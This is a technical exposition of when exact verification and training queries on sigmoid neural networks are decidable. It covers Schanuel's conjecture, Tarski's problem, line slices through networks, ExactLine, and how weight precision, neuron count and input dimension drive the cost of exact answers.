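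The left side simplifies to ln(1 − 1/r²) and the right side to ln(1 − 1/s). For r = 2 and s = 4, both are ln(3/4). So five neurons define squaring: their outputs are the five fractions in the equation, and their inputs satisfy a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ = a₄ − a₅. Squaring gives the product of any p and q between 0 and 1, because 2pq = (p + q + 1)² − (p + 1)² − (q + 1)² + 1, where all the numbers squared lie between 1 and 3. Products in turn give exponentials of negative numbers, because if z < 0 and w = σ(z), then e^z is the number y between 0 and 1 with y − yw = w. These exponentials allow arithmetic without bounds. Let an input α = ln A stand for the positive number A. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their logarithms, and A + B = C becomes e^(α − γ) + e^(β − γ) = 1, in which both exponents are negative. Every other real number is a difference of two positive ones. The same exponentials also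 define Y = e^X for 0 < X < 1. Here ln Y = X = e^(ln X), and ln X is negative, so the input that stands for Y must equal the exponential of the input that stands for X.

These steps translate every existential sentence about real arithmetic with a bounded exponential into linear conditions on one layer of sigmoid neurons. Together with Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem, which Isac and colleagues use, this translation makes deciding linear joint queries on one hidden layer equivalent to Tarski's problem.

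Steps 1 to 4 impose separate linear equations on the inputs and the outputs, so they stay within the decidable case and express ordinary real arithmetic. Only step 5 contains a joint condition, and the guarantee no longer holds once an input has to equal a number computed from the outputs.

If a network can also use ReLU neurons, it can encode the joint conditions itself. ReLU neurons can carry an input through a layer unchanged, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The reachability reduction of Isac and colleagues then builds the conditions into a slightly larger network whose single output must reach zero. For example, to combine a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, the new network computes −max(0, −a) − max(0, −b), which is zero if both hold and negative otherwise. An additional input ε between 0 and 1 handles strict inequalities. Deep networks that mix sigmoid and ReLU neurons are therefore as hard as Tarski's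 problem even with separate conditions.

### A second hidden layer

For a one-hidden-layer network with a linear output layer, it is always possible to decide whether the output at a rational input is exactly θ. With two hidden layers the guarantee fails at once. At x = 1, the network σ(σ(x)) outputs about 0.6750375. This equals a rational number θ exactly if

e^σ(1) = θ/(1 − θ).

The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem does not cover e^σ(1). Schanuel's conjecture, applied to 1 and σ(1), would imply that e and e^σ(1) are algebraically independent, so no rational θ could satisfy the equation. For a particular θ such as 27/40 = 0.675, seven digits are enough to show the output is larger. There is no known proof that Richardson's zero test stops for every two-layer network and every threshold.

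Exact equality does occur. The network

σ(σ(x) − 1/2) + σ(σ(−x) − 1/2)

outputs exactly 1 at every input, since the two inner expressions always add up to zero.

Kojelis and Lutz face the same difficulty with nested exponentials in graph neural networks, where each vertex adds up its neighbours' values and applies an activation function to the result. If the possible values are linearly independent over the rationals, the sum determines exactly which values the neighbours had and how often each occurred. The same argument applies to the next layer only if the new values are also linearly independent, and Kojelis and Lutz use Schanuel's conjecture to guarantee this.

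They also prove a partial converse for the activation functions eˣ, sinh and cosh. If such networks can distinguish graphs as well as a standard test does, in a setting where graphs may contain certain auxiliary vertices, then Schanuel's conjecture holds for the numbers that arise in the networks' computations. Any proof that the networks match the test in that setting would therefore also prove these instances of the conjecture.

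Joint linear conditions let a single hidden layer imitate any number of layers. Take the query whether σ(2σ(x) − 1) can reach 3/5. A layer with two inputs x and h and two unconnected neurons

y₁ = σ(x), y₂ = σ(2h − 1)

expresses the same query through the conditions h = y₁ and y₂ ≥ 3/5. In general, every neuron whose output feeds a later layer gets an extra input and an equation that sets the input equal to the output. Ten layers of 100 neurons become one layer of 1,000 neurons with 900 extra inputs and 900 equations. A procedure for one hidden layer with joint linear conditions would thus be a procedure for sigmoid networks of every depth.

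The five-step derivation does not work for deep sigmoid networks with separate conditions, because step 5 requires an input to equal a number computed from the outputs, and sigmoid layers cannot pass an input on unchanged. Such networks are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds, but this argument does not show whether they are as hard as Tarski's problem.

### A sigmoid on the output

Many classifiers that choose between two classes end in a single sigmoid neuron. As Bollig describes, the choice depends on whether its output exceeds a threshold. Let the output be σ(g(x)), where g is a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Then

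σ(g(x)) ≥ c exactly when g(x) ≥ ln(c/(1 − c)).

For c = 1/2, the logarithm is zero and nothing changes. Any other rational c introduces a transcendental threshold, in addition to the powers of e that come from the biases and input limits.

For example, can the output of σ(9σ(x + 1) − 9σ(x)) reach 9/10? The largest value of σ(x + 1) − σ(x) is (√e − 1)/(√e + 1), so the answer is yes exactly if

9(√e − 1)/(√e + 1) ≥ ln 9.

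The left side is about 2.2043 and the right side about 2.1972, so the output reaches 9/10, with a maximum of about 0.9006. In general, quantifier elimination leaves polynomials in e^(1/B) and ln(c/(1 − c)), and the procedure requires a proof that e and the logarithm are algebraically independent. As with e and ln φ, this independence is unproven but would follow from Schanuel's conjecture.

If the hidden layer has no biases and zero is the only constant in the input limits, e does not occur in the formula. The logarithm is then the only transcendental constant, and Lindemann's theorem again suffices. With a second threshold, it may no longer suffice. If the output has to lie between 2/3 and 3/4, for example, the formula contains both ln 2 and ln 3. Baker's theorem rules out linear relations between these two numbers, but the formula may contain polynomials of higher degree, which the theorem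 does not cover.

Comparing two outputs avoids the logarithm. The sigmoid is increasing, so σ(g₁) ≥ σ(g₂) exactly when g₁ ≥ g₂. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, also preserves order, so determining which class has the highest probability stays within the decidable case. Requiring a minimum probability takes the problem outside that case. With two classes, a probability of at least 9/10 means g₁ − g₂ ≥ ln 9. With three or more classes, the condition contains a sum of exponentials of scores, which leads to the same nesting as a second hidden layer.

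A designer can also put the threshold on the score g(x) instead of the probability. A rational threshold, such as g(x) ≥ 2, corresponds to a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.881 and needs no logarithm. For a fixed probability such as 9/10, one can run the exact procedure twice, with the rational thresholds 2.1972 and 2.1973, which lie on either side of ln 9. If the two answers agree, they are also the answer for 9/10. If they differ, rational thresholds closer to ln 9 will eventually give matching answers, unless the highest score is exactly ln 9.

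### Irrational weights

The substitution fails for a layer with the neurons σ(x) and σ(√2·x), even though it has only one input. Without biases, this pair still causes no difficulty for separate conditions. If the output touched an algebraic threshold at ξ without crossing it, then e^ξ and e^(√2·ξ) would satisfy two polynomial equations with algebraic coefficients. Once repeated factors are removed, these equations have only finitely many common solutions, all algebraic. But if e^ξ is algebraic and different from 1, then e^(√2·ξ) is transcendental by the Gelfond–Schneider theorem. So ξ = 0 is the only possible touching point. At an input limit such as x = 1, e and e^√2 are algebraically independent by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem.

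A rational bias removes this guarantee. For the neurons σ(x + 1) and σ(√2·x), the equations at a touching point have coefficients that contain e. Their solutions e^ξ and e^(√2·ξ) then depend algebraically on e and need not be algebraic, so the Gelfond–Schneider theorem no longer applies. The same bias causes no such problem when the weights are rational. A third independent weight, such as √3, has a similar effect even without biases, because two equations no longer determine three exponentials.

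Numerical evidence cannot replace the missing guarantees. D'Aquino and Eterović cite an example by H. L. Montgomery in which two sums of exponentials get arbitrarily close along a sequence of points but are not equal at any of them.

This case matters less in practice than the others because a trained network's stored weights are always rational. Irrational weights arise when a designer specifies an exact factor such as 1/√2.

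### Training as a query about weights

In training, the data are fixed and the weights are unknown. Hankala and colleagues ask whether some choice of real weights and biases brings the total error on given rational data below, or exactly to, a given threshold. For networks with sigmoid and identity neurons, they show that this problem and the existential theory of the real exponential field can be translated into each other in polynomial time, so an algorithm for exact training would settle Tarski's problem.

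Hankala and colleagues' proof represents each variable by the weight of one connection. A sigmoid neuron can apply σ to this weight while an identity neuron passes it on unchanged, so the weight occurs both inside and outside an exponential, which is another form of joint condition. The architectures are unusual in that many connections have a fixed weight of 1 and all biases are zero. They leave open whether the result holds for fully connected networks in which every weight and bias is trainable.

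For one hidden layer with a linear output layer, the substitution from the previous section gives an answer. The output at a data point d is

c + Σ aₖσ(wₖ·d + bₖ),

where a, b, c and w are now the unknowns. The hidden weights and biases occur only inside exponentials, with rational coefficients from the data, and the output weights occur only outside. Replacing the exponentials by positive variables turns the problem into real arithmetic, provided that the error is a polynomial in the outputs. So exact training of such a network is decidable without any conjecture. It becomes a different problem if the same weight also appears outside the sigmoids.

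### Open questions and undecidable ones

None of this shows that queries on feed-forward sigmoid networks are undecidable, and nobody has proved that even for joint conditions.

Hankala and colleagues prove that training is undecidable for networks with sine neurons. The zeros of the sine function can be used to define the integers, so formulas with sine can express any question about whether an equation has integer solutions. O-minimality rules out such a definition using the real exponential function.

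Hankala and colleagues also show that a program can confirm every true existential sentence containing only strict inequalities, though it may run forever on false ones. This holds for the sigmoid and other functions that a program can approximate. A solution to strict inequalities remains a solution after a small enough change, so some rational point is also a solution, and a search through all rational points will find it. This argument does not extend to equations, which even a small change can violate, and the conditions that tie an input to an output are equations.

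Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, note that exact verification for smooth activation functions such as tanh rests on unproved hypotheses. Their own undecidability theorem is about ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, applied repeatedly to their own output. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region ever reaches a target region. This is undecidable because the repeated network can simulate any computer program. The problem becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited. It is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that its length equals its value, and complete for nondeterministic exponential time if the limit is written in binary.

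The simulation has to be exact because each simulated tape move multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k moves. A sigmoid network can only approximate the ReLU construction, so this proof does not establish undecidability for repeated sigmoid networks. Isac and colleagues mention separate results showing that recurrent sigmoid networks can simulate any computer. None of these arguments applies to a feed-forward network, which has a fixed number of layers.

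Allowing a tolerance removes the dependence on Schanuel's conjecture. In Bournez and colleagues' version, a program must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the target region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. To confirm a yes, it is enough to guess a suitable rational input and evaluate the network to a precision of δ/4, which never requires a zero test. The problem therefore has an algorithm that always stops, but it is still NP-complete for sigmoid and tanh networks with six neurons per layer. The proof simulates a ReLU network of width four, using two additional neurons to approximate each ReLU.

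In the table, "conditional" means decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds, with no unconditional proof known. The cases equivalent to Tarski's problem are also decidable under the conjecture, and an unconditional algorithm for any of them would solve that problem.

| Network and query | Status |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, rational weights, separate conditions | Decidable |
| The same layer with a disc as the input set | Conditional |
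| One hidden layer, linear or polynomial joint conditions | Equivalent to Tarski's problem |
| Two or more hidden layers of sigmoids, separate conditions | Conditional |
| Deep networks mixing sigmoid and ReLU, separate conditions | Equivalent to Tarski's problem |
| One hidden layer and a sigmoid output, threshold 1/2 or comparison of two outputs | Decidable |
| One hidden layer with biases and a sigmoid output, other rational thresholds | Conditional |
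| One input, weights 1 and √2, no biases, separate conditions | Decidable |
| The same weights with rational biases, or with √3 as a third weight | Conditional |
| Exact training, one hidden layer, all weights free, polynomial error | Decidable |
| Exact training, arbitrary architectures with sigmoid and identity neurons | Equivalent to Tarski's problem |
| Exact training with sine neurons | Undecidable |
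| ReLU network of width four, repeated without a limit | Undecidable |
| Sigmoid or tanh network of width six, with a tolerance | Decidable, NP-complete |

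## Straight-line slices through larger networks

A disc of inputs, a joint condition or a second hidden layer can each remove the guarantee of an exact answer. Asking the question only along a straight line restores part of it. Every point on the line through p with direction v has the form x = p + λv, and on this line a first-layer neuron σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) becomes

σ(λ(wᵢ·v) + wᵢ·p + bᵢ).

On the line p + λv, a first-layer neuron with weight vector wᵢ and bias bᵢ becomes a neuron with the single input λ, weight wᵢ·v and bias wᵢ·p + bᵢ. Later layers are unchanged. If p, v and the network's parameters are rational, the slice is a one-input network with rational parameters and as many neurons as before. For example, the segment between two stored images q and r is the slice with p = q, v = r − q and λ between 0 and 1, and it has one input however many pixels the images have.

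### What the restriction changes

For one hidden layer and separate conditions, exact answers exist with any number of inputs, so a slice only makes them easier to compute. On a slice, quantifier elimination removes one variable, t = e^(λ/D), instead of one for each input.

Restricting the input to a line also restores the guarantee for curved input sets. A line meets the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 in a segment whose endpoints are algebraic values of λ. Any other region defined by polynomial conditions also gives algebraic endpoints, though the line may meet it in several segments. The constants in the formula are then exponentials of algebraic numbers, which the procedure handles the same way it handles irrational algebraic biases.

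Joint conditions also become easier on the slice. The condition "output ≥ first input" compares the output with p₁ + λv₁, which is the one-input problem from before. The only obstacle is a possible touching point at a transcendental λ. This obstacle disappears if the network has no biases and the line passes through the origin, because the slice then has no biases either and the procedure of Achatz and colleagues applies.

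The direction has to be rational up to a common factor. The direction (1, √2) would turn integer weights into irrational ones.

### The diagonal of the three-neuron network

Take the network f = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) again and set x₁ = x₂ = λ. With t = e^λ, the slice is

2σ(λ) − σ(2λ) = (t³ − t² + 2t)/((1 + t)(1 + t²)).

Does it reach 3/4 for some λ between 0 and 1? Multiplying out gives

t³ − 7t² + 5t − 3 ≥ 0 for some t between 1 and e.

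Since e is less than 3, t − 7 is less than −4 on this interval. The left side is therefore less than −4t² + 5t − 3, which is negative for every t, so the answer is no.

The slice rises with λ, so it reaches its maximum on the segment at t = e. That maximum is 0.5813, the same as on the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The same kind of polynomial gives the threshold crossings. For a threshold of 0.55, the condition is 9t³ − 31t² + 29t − 11 ≥ 0, and its only root between 1 and e is t ≈ 2.2565. The output is therefore at least 0.55 exactly when λ is between about 0.8138 and 1. If λ is allowed to exceed 1, the output reaches 3/4 at λ ≈ 1.837.

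### What a slice proves

Any input on a slice that violates a property also violates it for the whole network. The claim that f stays below 0.55 on the unit square is false, and the crossing point can be used to find counterexamples. One is x₁ = x₂ = 0.9, where evaluating the network gives about 0.564.

A slice with no violation does not by itself rule out violations off the line. In the extreme case of the network f, two terms cancel or add up to 1 on each of the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −x₁, so the output there is exactly 1/2. Exact checks on these three slices would find no violation of the claim that the output never exceeds 0.51, although the output is 0.5813 at (1, 1) and tends to 1 further along the diagonal.

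We can extend the result on the diagonal to nearby points by bounding how fast f changes. Each partial derivative of f is a difference of two numbers between 0 and 1/4, so changing one input by d changes the output by at most d/4. Any point of the unit square can be reached from the diagonal by changing one input by |x₁ − x₂|. The maximum of f on the diagonal is 0.5813, so f stays below 3/4 wherever |x₁ − x₂| is at most 0.67.

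Two corners of the square remain uncovered. The slice x₁ = λ + 4/5, x₂ = λ, with λ between 0 and 1/5, has a maximum of about 0.512 and covers one corner. Its mirror image covers the other, so three slices and a slope bound are enough to answer the question for the whole square. This method becomes impractical in higher dimensions because the number of parallel lines needed to cover a box grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

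### Slices through deeper networks

On a few special lines, even a network with two hidden layers keeps the guarantee. Consider

N(x₁, x₂) = σ(σ(x₁) + σ(x₂)) − σ(σ(x₁)).

On the diagonal, both first-layer neurons output the same number y = σ(λ), and N equals σ(2y) − σ(y). As λ runs over the whole line, y takes every value strictly between 0 and 1. The query then concerns a one-hidden-layer network with input y, so the exact procedure applies. It shows that N stays below σ(2) − σ(1) ≈ 0.1497 on the diagonal and so never reaches 0.15. Off the diagonal, N can exceed 0.15, as at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, where it is about 0.164. A bound such as λ ≤ 1 introduces the constant e^σ(1), and the guarantee no longer holds.

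On most lines the first-layer neurons change at different rates. For x₁ = λ and x₂ = 2λ, the second layer contains e^(σ(λ) + σ(2λ)), and no substitution removes the nesting. The slice is still an exp-log function, and Strzeboński's method isolates the real roots of such functions. An exp-log function has finitely many real roots unless it is zero on an interval, so a slice through a sigmoid network of any depth crosses a threshold finitely many times. Other smooth functions can have infinitely many roots. *Isolating Bounded and Unbounded Real Roots of a Mixed Trigonometric-Polynomial* (2023) gives sin x and 2x·sin x + 1 as examples.

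The method extends the pseudo-derivatives of the one-variable procedure, which divides only by powers of eˣ. Hong and Strzeboński (2017), in *Algorithm for computing semi-Fourier sequences of expressions involving exponentiations and integrations*, allow multiplication by any function that is never zero, before and after each differentiation. In their example, eˣ + e^(x²), the algorithm first divides by eˣ and reaches a constant after two differentiations:

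1 + e^(x² − x), 2x − 1, 2.

Far to the left, the signs in this list are +, −, +, which is two sign changes. Far to the right, there are no sign changes. The decrease in sign changes from left to right equals the number of roots, counted with multiplicity, or exceeds it by an even number, so the function has either two roots or none. The first function in the list has a minimum of 1 + e^(−1/4) at x = 1/2. This is positive, so there are no roots.

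The turning point here is rational, but in a slice through a deep network it is usually a root of another function with nested exponentials and has no simple formula. Karimov and colleagues also describe a version of Richardson's zero test that accepts such roots.

Determining the sign at such a root depends on Schanuel's conjecture, as it does at the touching points of one-layer networks. The same test is needed to recognise that a function is zero everywhere when its formula does not make this obvious, as Strzeboński (2019) points out in *Asymptotic Solutions of Polynomial Equations with Exp-Log Coefficients*. The two-layer network that always outputs 1 produces such a function when the threshold is 1. Building the list of derivatives and counting sign changes at points where all the signs are known require no conjecture.

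Software for such equations exists. According to Wolfram's *Solve an Equation Involving Exp and Log over the Reals*, version 7 of the computer algebra system Mathematica finds all real solutions of a one-variable equation with arbitrary compositions of exp and log. An example in the documentation from Wolfram has a nested exponential:

e^(2eˣ) − ln(x² + 1) − 20x = 11.

It has exactly two real solutions, near −0.352 and 0.383.

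The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Chen and Ge report that the implementation of Strzeboński's procedure uses a heuristic in place of Richardson's zero test. If the heuristic treated a very small number as zero, the program could report that a slice touches a threshold when it narrowly misses. Chen and Ge add that very large or very small numbers can require infeasible precision.

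*Calcium* (2020), which presents a library for exact computation with real and complex numbers, illustrates the precision problem with exp(−e^(−e^N)). For N = 10, this number differs from 1 only at about the 9,566th decimal place. Sigmoid networks with moderate weights and inputs avoid such extreme nested exponentials because every layer's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the weights limit the exponents in the next layer. They can still require many digits when the function comes very close to zero at a turning point without reaching it.

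### Exact lines through ReLU networks

Restricting the input to a line has made exact analysis possible for much larger ReLU networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that divides a line segment into pieces so that the network is affine on each piece.

The paper's introductory example is a loan-scoring network with two ReLU neurons. The segment runs from an applicant aged 20 who earns $30,000 a year to one aged 30 who earns $50,000. At a fraction λ of the way along it, the arguments of the neurons are 3λ − 1 and 4 − 6λ. These change sign at λ = 1/3 and λ = 2/3, so the segment has three linear pieces. For deeper networks, the algorithm passes each piece to the next layer and divides it again where necessary.

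With sigmoids instead of ReLUs, the neurons pass through 1/2 at the same two values of λ, but the pieces between those values are curved. Each ReLU breakpoint can be found with one division, but finding where a sigmoid network crosses a threshold requires solving an equation that involves all the neurons.

With l ReLU layers of d units each, there are at most on the order of dˡ pieces, which is polynomial in d when l is fixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large networks for ImageNet, a standard image collection, because of very large max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each group of inputs. The implementation uses floating-point numbers, so the breakpoints can be slightly off.

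The first application of ExactLine was to a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On a line of head-on encounters at varying distances, the network mostly advised a weak left turn, but the exact analysis found a stretch of "strong left" advice that the sampled points had missed. The same comparison between outputs is exactly decidable on a slice through a sigmoid network with one hidden layer.

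The second application was integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in the network's output among its inputs. It averages each partial derivative along the segment from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. On three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual sampling method had average errors of about 24 to 45 percent. The exact calculation needed one gradient for each linear piece, an average of about 2,600 to 14,100 per image.

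For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, the integral has a closed form. If aᵢ are the output weights and cᵢ = wᵢ·p + bᵢ, the share of input j on the segment from p to p + v is

vⱼ · Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ · (σ(wᵢ·v + cᵢ) − σ(cᵢ))/(wᵢ·v),

with σ′(cᵢ) in place of the fraction when wᵢ·v = 0. For f on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each input's share is about 0.0407, and together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 0.5813. The formula evaluates at most two sigmoids per neuron and involves no quantifier elimination, so it also works for layers with thousands of neurons.

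Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested an explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The explanation assumes that the network is linear between an image and its altered version. They found many linear pieces on the line between the two, and the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along that line by more than 250 percent on average. A sigmoid network generally has no linear pieces to count, but the gradient comparison also works for it.

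As future work, the ExactLine paper suggests searching lines for counterexamples before starting a more expensive verifier. This search would be equally useful for sigmoid networks. The paper also describes a plan to extend ExactLine to tanh by enclosing the curve between linear functions, which would give bounds on the output along the line instead of exact values.

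## How weights, neurons and inputs drive the cost of exact answers

A slice has only one variable, but the polynomial that describes it can have a very high degree. For example, the slice might be the segment between two images of 28 × 28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255, in a network whose first-layer weights are integer multiples of 1/127. Each neuron's weight on the slice is then a sum of 784 products. Scaled to an integer, this weight becomes an exponent of t and can be as large as 784 · 127 · 255, about 25 million.

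Decidability guarantees that a procedure stops, but its running time depends on the size of the polynomials involved. The precision of the weights determines their degree, the number of neurons limits the number of terms, and the number of inputs determines how many variables the procedure must eliminate.

### Weight precision and the degree

In a one-input network whose weights have common denominator D, substituting t = e^(x/D) gives neuron i the integer exponent kᵢ = Dwᵢ. Clearing denominators then turns a threshold condition into a polynomial inequality of degree at most |k₁| + … + |k_N|.

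Rounding the weights more coarsely gives smaller integers but changes the network. If rounding changes each weight by at most δ, each neuron's argument changes by at most δ|x|. The output then changes by at most δ|x|/4 times the sum of the |aᵢ|, by the same slope bound as for altered biases. The table applies both bounds to ten neurons with weights at most 1 in size. The last column assumes inputs between −1 and 1, output weights at most 1 in size and unchanged biases.

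| Precision of the weights | Largest exponent per neuron | Degree for ten neurons | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal | 10 | 100 | 0.125 |
| 8-bit integers divided by 127 | 127 | 1,270 | 0.0098 |
| Three decimals | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.00125 |
| Multiples of 2⁻²⁴ | 16,777,216 | about 1.7 · 10⁸ | 0.000000075 |

The last row approximates 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for trained weights. Between 1/2 and 1, these numbers are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, but smaller numbers are more finely spaced. A weight near 0.001 is a multiple of 2⁻³³, and keeping it exact raises the bound on the degree to about 9 · 10¹⁰.

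The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues uses the product of the denominators as its scaling factor. This would be much worse in a program, because ten three-decimal weights can then produce exponents near 10³⁰ instead of at most 1,000.

### A proof about the rounded network

Consider the network σ(1.996x) − σ(x) and the query whether its output reaches 0.15. The weights are 499/250 and 250/250, so with t = e^(x/250) the condition is

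3t⁷⁴⁹ − 17t⁴⁹⁹ + 23t²⁵⁰ + 3 ≤ 0 for some t > 0.

Rounding 1.996 to 2.00 gives σ(2x) − σ(x), and the condition, now with t = eˣ, shrinks to

3t³ − 17t² + 23t + 3 ≤ 0 for some t > 0.

The degree falls from 749 to 3, but the answer changes. The rounded network's maximum, about 0.15014, reaches the threshold, whereas the original's, about 0.14974, is below it.

As with altered biases, an answer for the 8-bit version also holds for the original network if the margin is large enough. Under the table's assumptions, if the 8-bit version of a ten-neuron network never exceeds 0.9, the original never exceeds 0.91. If a device runs the 8-bit version, that version's weights are the right ones to verify, although the device's arithmetic may also round.

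Rounding can also remove the exponential. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the sigmoid with a lookup table that gives two-decimal outputs for arguments between −20 and 20, and uses 0 or 1 outside that range. It uses the table for speed, because its solvers handle multiplication and division poorly. The proofs apply to the network with the table. If the table rounds to the nearest hundredth, each neuron's output can be off by up to 0.005, and the weighted sum of ten neurons with output weights up to 1 can be off by up to 0.05.

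### Neurons and the number of terms

The limit of 2^N terms, one for each subset of the neurons, is 1,024 for ten neurons and about a million for twenty. A polynomial of degree n has at most n + 1 terms, so many subsets must share an exponent when the weights are coarse. With 8-bit weights, 100 neurons have about 1.3 · 10³⁰ subsets but at most 12,701 different exponents. A program can avoid listing the subsets by multiplying the factors together one at a time and adding up coefficients with equal exponents.

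With 24-bit weights, the 2^N limit is smaller for up to 28 neurons. The polynomial is then sparse (most of its coefficients are zero). The example with 1.996 has degree 749 but only four terms.

The usual algorithms for isolating roots run no faster when a polynomial has missing terms. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Computing Real Roots of Sparse Polynomials* (Sagraloff, 2014) gives the best previously known bound for polynomials of degree n with τ-bit integer coefficients as on the order of n²τ bit operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Sagraloff's algorithm for polynomials with m terms needs on the order of m⁴nτ. It differentiates repeatedly, divides out powers of the variable and works back up from the last derivative, much as the one-variable procedure does with powers of eˣ.

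The sparse bound is better only if m⁴ < n. With 2^N terms, this holds for up to six neurons with 24-bit weights, but only up to two with three-decimal weights. For ten neurons with no biases and three-decimal output weights, the coefficients have about 24 bits. The dense bound is then roughly 4 · 10⁷ operations with 8-bit hidden weights, 2 · 10⁹ with three-decimal hidden weights and 7 · 10¹⁷ with hidden weights that are multiples of 2⁻²⁴. These figures are rough estimates because they leave out constants and logarithms.

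Such bounds allow for roots that lie extremely close together. Sagraloff shows that some polynomials with only four terms have roots so close that writing down the isolating intervals takes on the order of nτ bits. Two neurons also give four terms, but their exponents and coefficients are tied to each other, and it is unclear whether a network can produce such an extreme case. Ordinary inputs need far less precision. One of Sagraloff's examples is

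x⁵⁰ − 4x⁴⁸ + 4x⁴⁶ − x⁴ + 4x² − 4.

The general bound requires the algorithm to shrink its intervals to a width of about 2⁻⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ before it evaluates a sign, although a width of 2⁻¹¹ is enough for one of the signs in the calculation.

Isolating the real roots of a dense polynomial takes a moderate amount of time. In 2006, *Univariate polynomial real root isolation* reported 0.27 seconds for a polynomial with 100 real roots and 1,376 seconds for one from the same family with 1,000. A threshold equation for a small network usually has far fewer real roots than its degree allows, because the number of sign changes in its coefficients limits how many it can have.

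### Biases without the full elimination

Biases put powers of s = e^(1/B) into the coefficients. Eliminating t then gives polynomials in s alone, which can have very high degree. For example, if the polynomial P(s, t) has degree 10⁴ in each variable, its discriminant with respect to t, which is zero at every s where P has a double root in t, can have degree about 2 · 10⁸ in s.

For a threshold query with one input, a much faster check is enough. It replaces s with a rational number such as 2 and uses Euclid's algorithm to test whether the resulting polynomial in t has a repeated factor. If it has none, and its degree has not dropped, the discriminant is not the zero polynomial. Because e^(1/B) is transcendental, the discriminant is also nonzero there, so the original polynomial has no double root and computing enough digits will determine every sign. In the earlier question of whether σ(x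 + 1) − σ(x) reaches 1/4, the polynomial is st² + (5 − 3s)t + 1. At s = 2 it becomes 2t² − t + 1, whose discriminant is −7, so there is no double root at s = e either.

If the polynomial has a repeated factor for every s, the program divides it out. If the repeated factor appears only at the chosen value of s, the program can use another value. A practical program could start with an ordinary numerical search and run the check only when the search fails to determine a sign.

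*Efficiently Computing Real Roots of Sparse Polynomials* (Jindal and Sagraloff, 2017) gives an algorithm that suits these polynomials because it needs only approximations of the nonzero coefficients, provided they can be made as accurate as necessary. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of terms and in the logarithm of the degree, and nearly proportional to the number of bits needed to express the distance between neighbouring real roots.

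High weight precision matters much less under this bound. For inputs between −1 and 1, t is very close to 1 when D is large, and two threshold crossings that are 0.1 apart in x are about 0.1/D apart in t. With D = 2²⁴, telling them apart in t takes only about 24 more bits than in x. The number of terms still doubles with every neuron, so the method is promising for a few neurons with floating-point weights but not for fifty.

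### Joint conditions with one exponential

When the input also appears outside the exponential, the functions contain both x and t, and the proved bounds are far larger. For a query with q functions whose degrees are at most d and whose coefficients are at most H in size, *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* proves a bound of

(2dH)^(O(q⁷d⁶))

operations, plus a smaller term for the length of the formula. For ten 8-bit neurons, d is about 1,270 and d⁶ about 4 · 10¹⁸. Even with a single function and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the bound is a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits.

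Most of this comes from determining signs at algebraic numbers. If an oracle supplies those signs, the number of remaining operations is polynomial in q and d, though the exponent is 13. The bisection methods of Achatz and colleagues and of McCallum and Weispfenning avoid the worst-case precision on easy inputs, but they have no known complexity bound.

A single neuron with n inputs and a joint condition requires eliminating the inputs first. The paper's bound is then (2dH)^((qd)^O(n)), which is doubly exponential in the number of inputs.

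### Inputs and quantifier elimination

With several inputs and separate conditions, the problem becomes real arithmetic with one positive variable for each input. The standard general method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into cells on which none of the polynomials changes sign, then tests one point in each cell. To find the cells, it removes the variables one at a time, replacing the polynomials with discriminants and similar expressions in the remaining variables.

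Eliminating a variable can roughly square the polynomial's degree each time. Ten neurons with 8-bit weights and two inputs give a polynomial of degree up to 1,270 in each variable. Its discriminant, which eliminates one variable, has degree up to 2,538 · 1,270, or about 3.2 million, in the other. With three inputs, eliminating a second variable can raise the degree to about 2 · 10¹³.

Sturm (2008), in *An Invitation to Discover REDLOG for Your Work*, describes the cost of CAD as doubly exponential in the total number of variables, including those without a quantifier. If a network has biases, s therefore adds one variable to this total, even though its value is known.

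Network queries have a simpler form than CAD allows for, because all their quantifiers say "there exists". Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti state a bound by Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy for such formulas. If there are n quantified variables, one free variable and m polynomials of degree at most d, the elimination takes about

(md + 1)^(2 · O(n))

steps, multiplied by a power of the formula's length. This is singly exponential in n. The degrees of the resulting polynomials in s are at most d^O(n), and so is the number of digits in their coefficients, up to similar factors.

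Ten 8-bit neurons with n inputs have a total degree of up to 1,270n. Even with a single inequality and a constant of 1 in the exponent, the formula gives about 4 · 10¹³ steps for two inputs and 10³⁸ for five.

Adding variables can reduce the degree. For example, t¹²⁷ is the product of t, t², t⁴ and so on up to t⁶⁴, so six squarings and six multiplications are enough to define it with equations of degree 2. But every intermediate result is a new variable, and each new variable greatly increases CAD's running time.

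### When many inputs do no harm

The procedure can often use fewer variables than the network has inputs. The output depends only on the arguments of the hidden neurons, so the procedure needs at most one variable per hidden neuron. The input region must then be described in terms of these arguments, which can be done with linear algebra.

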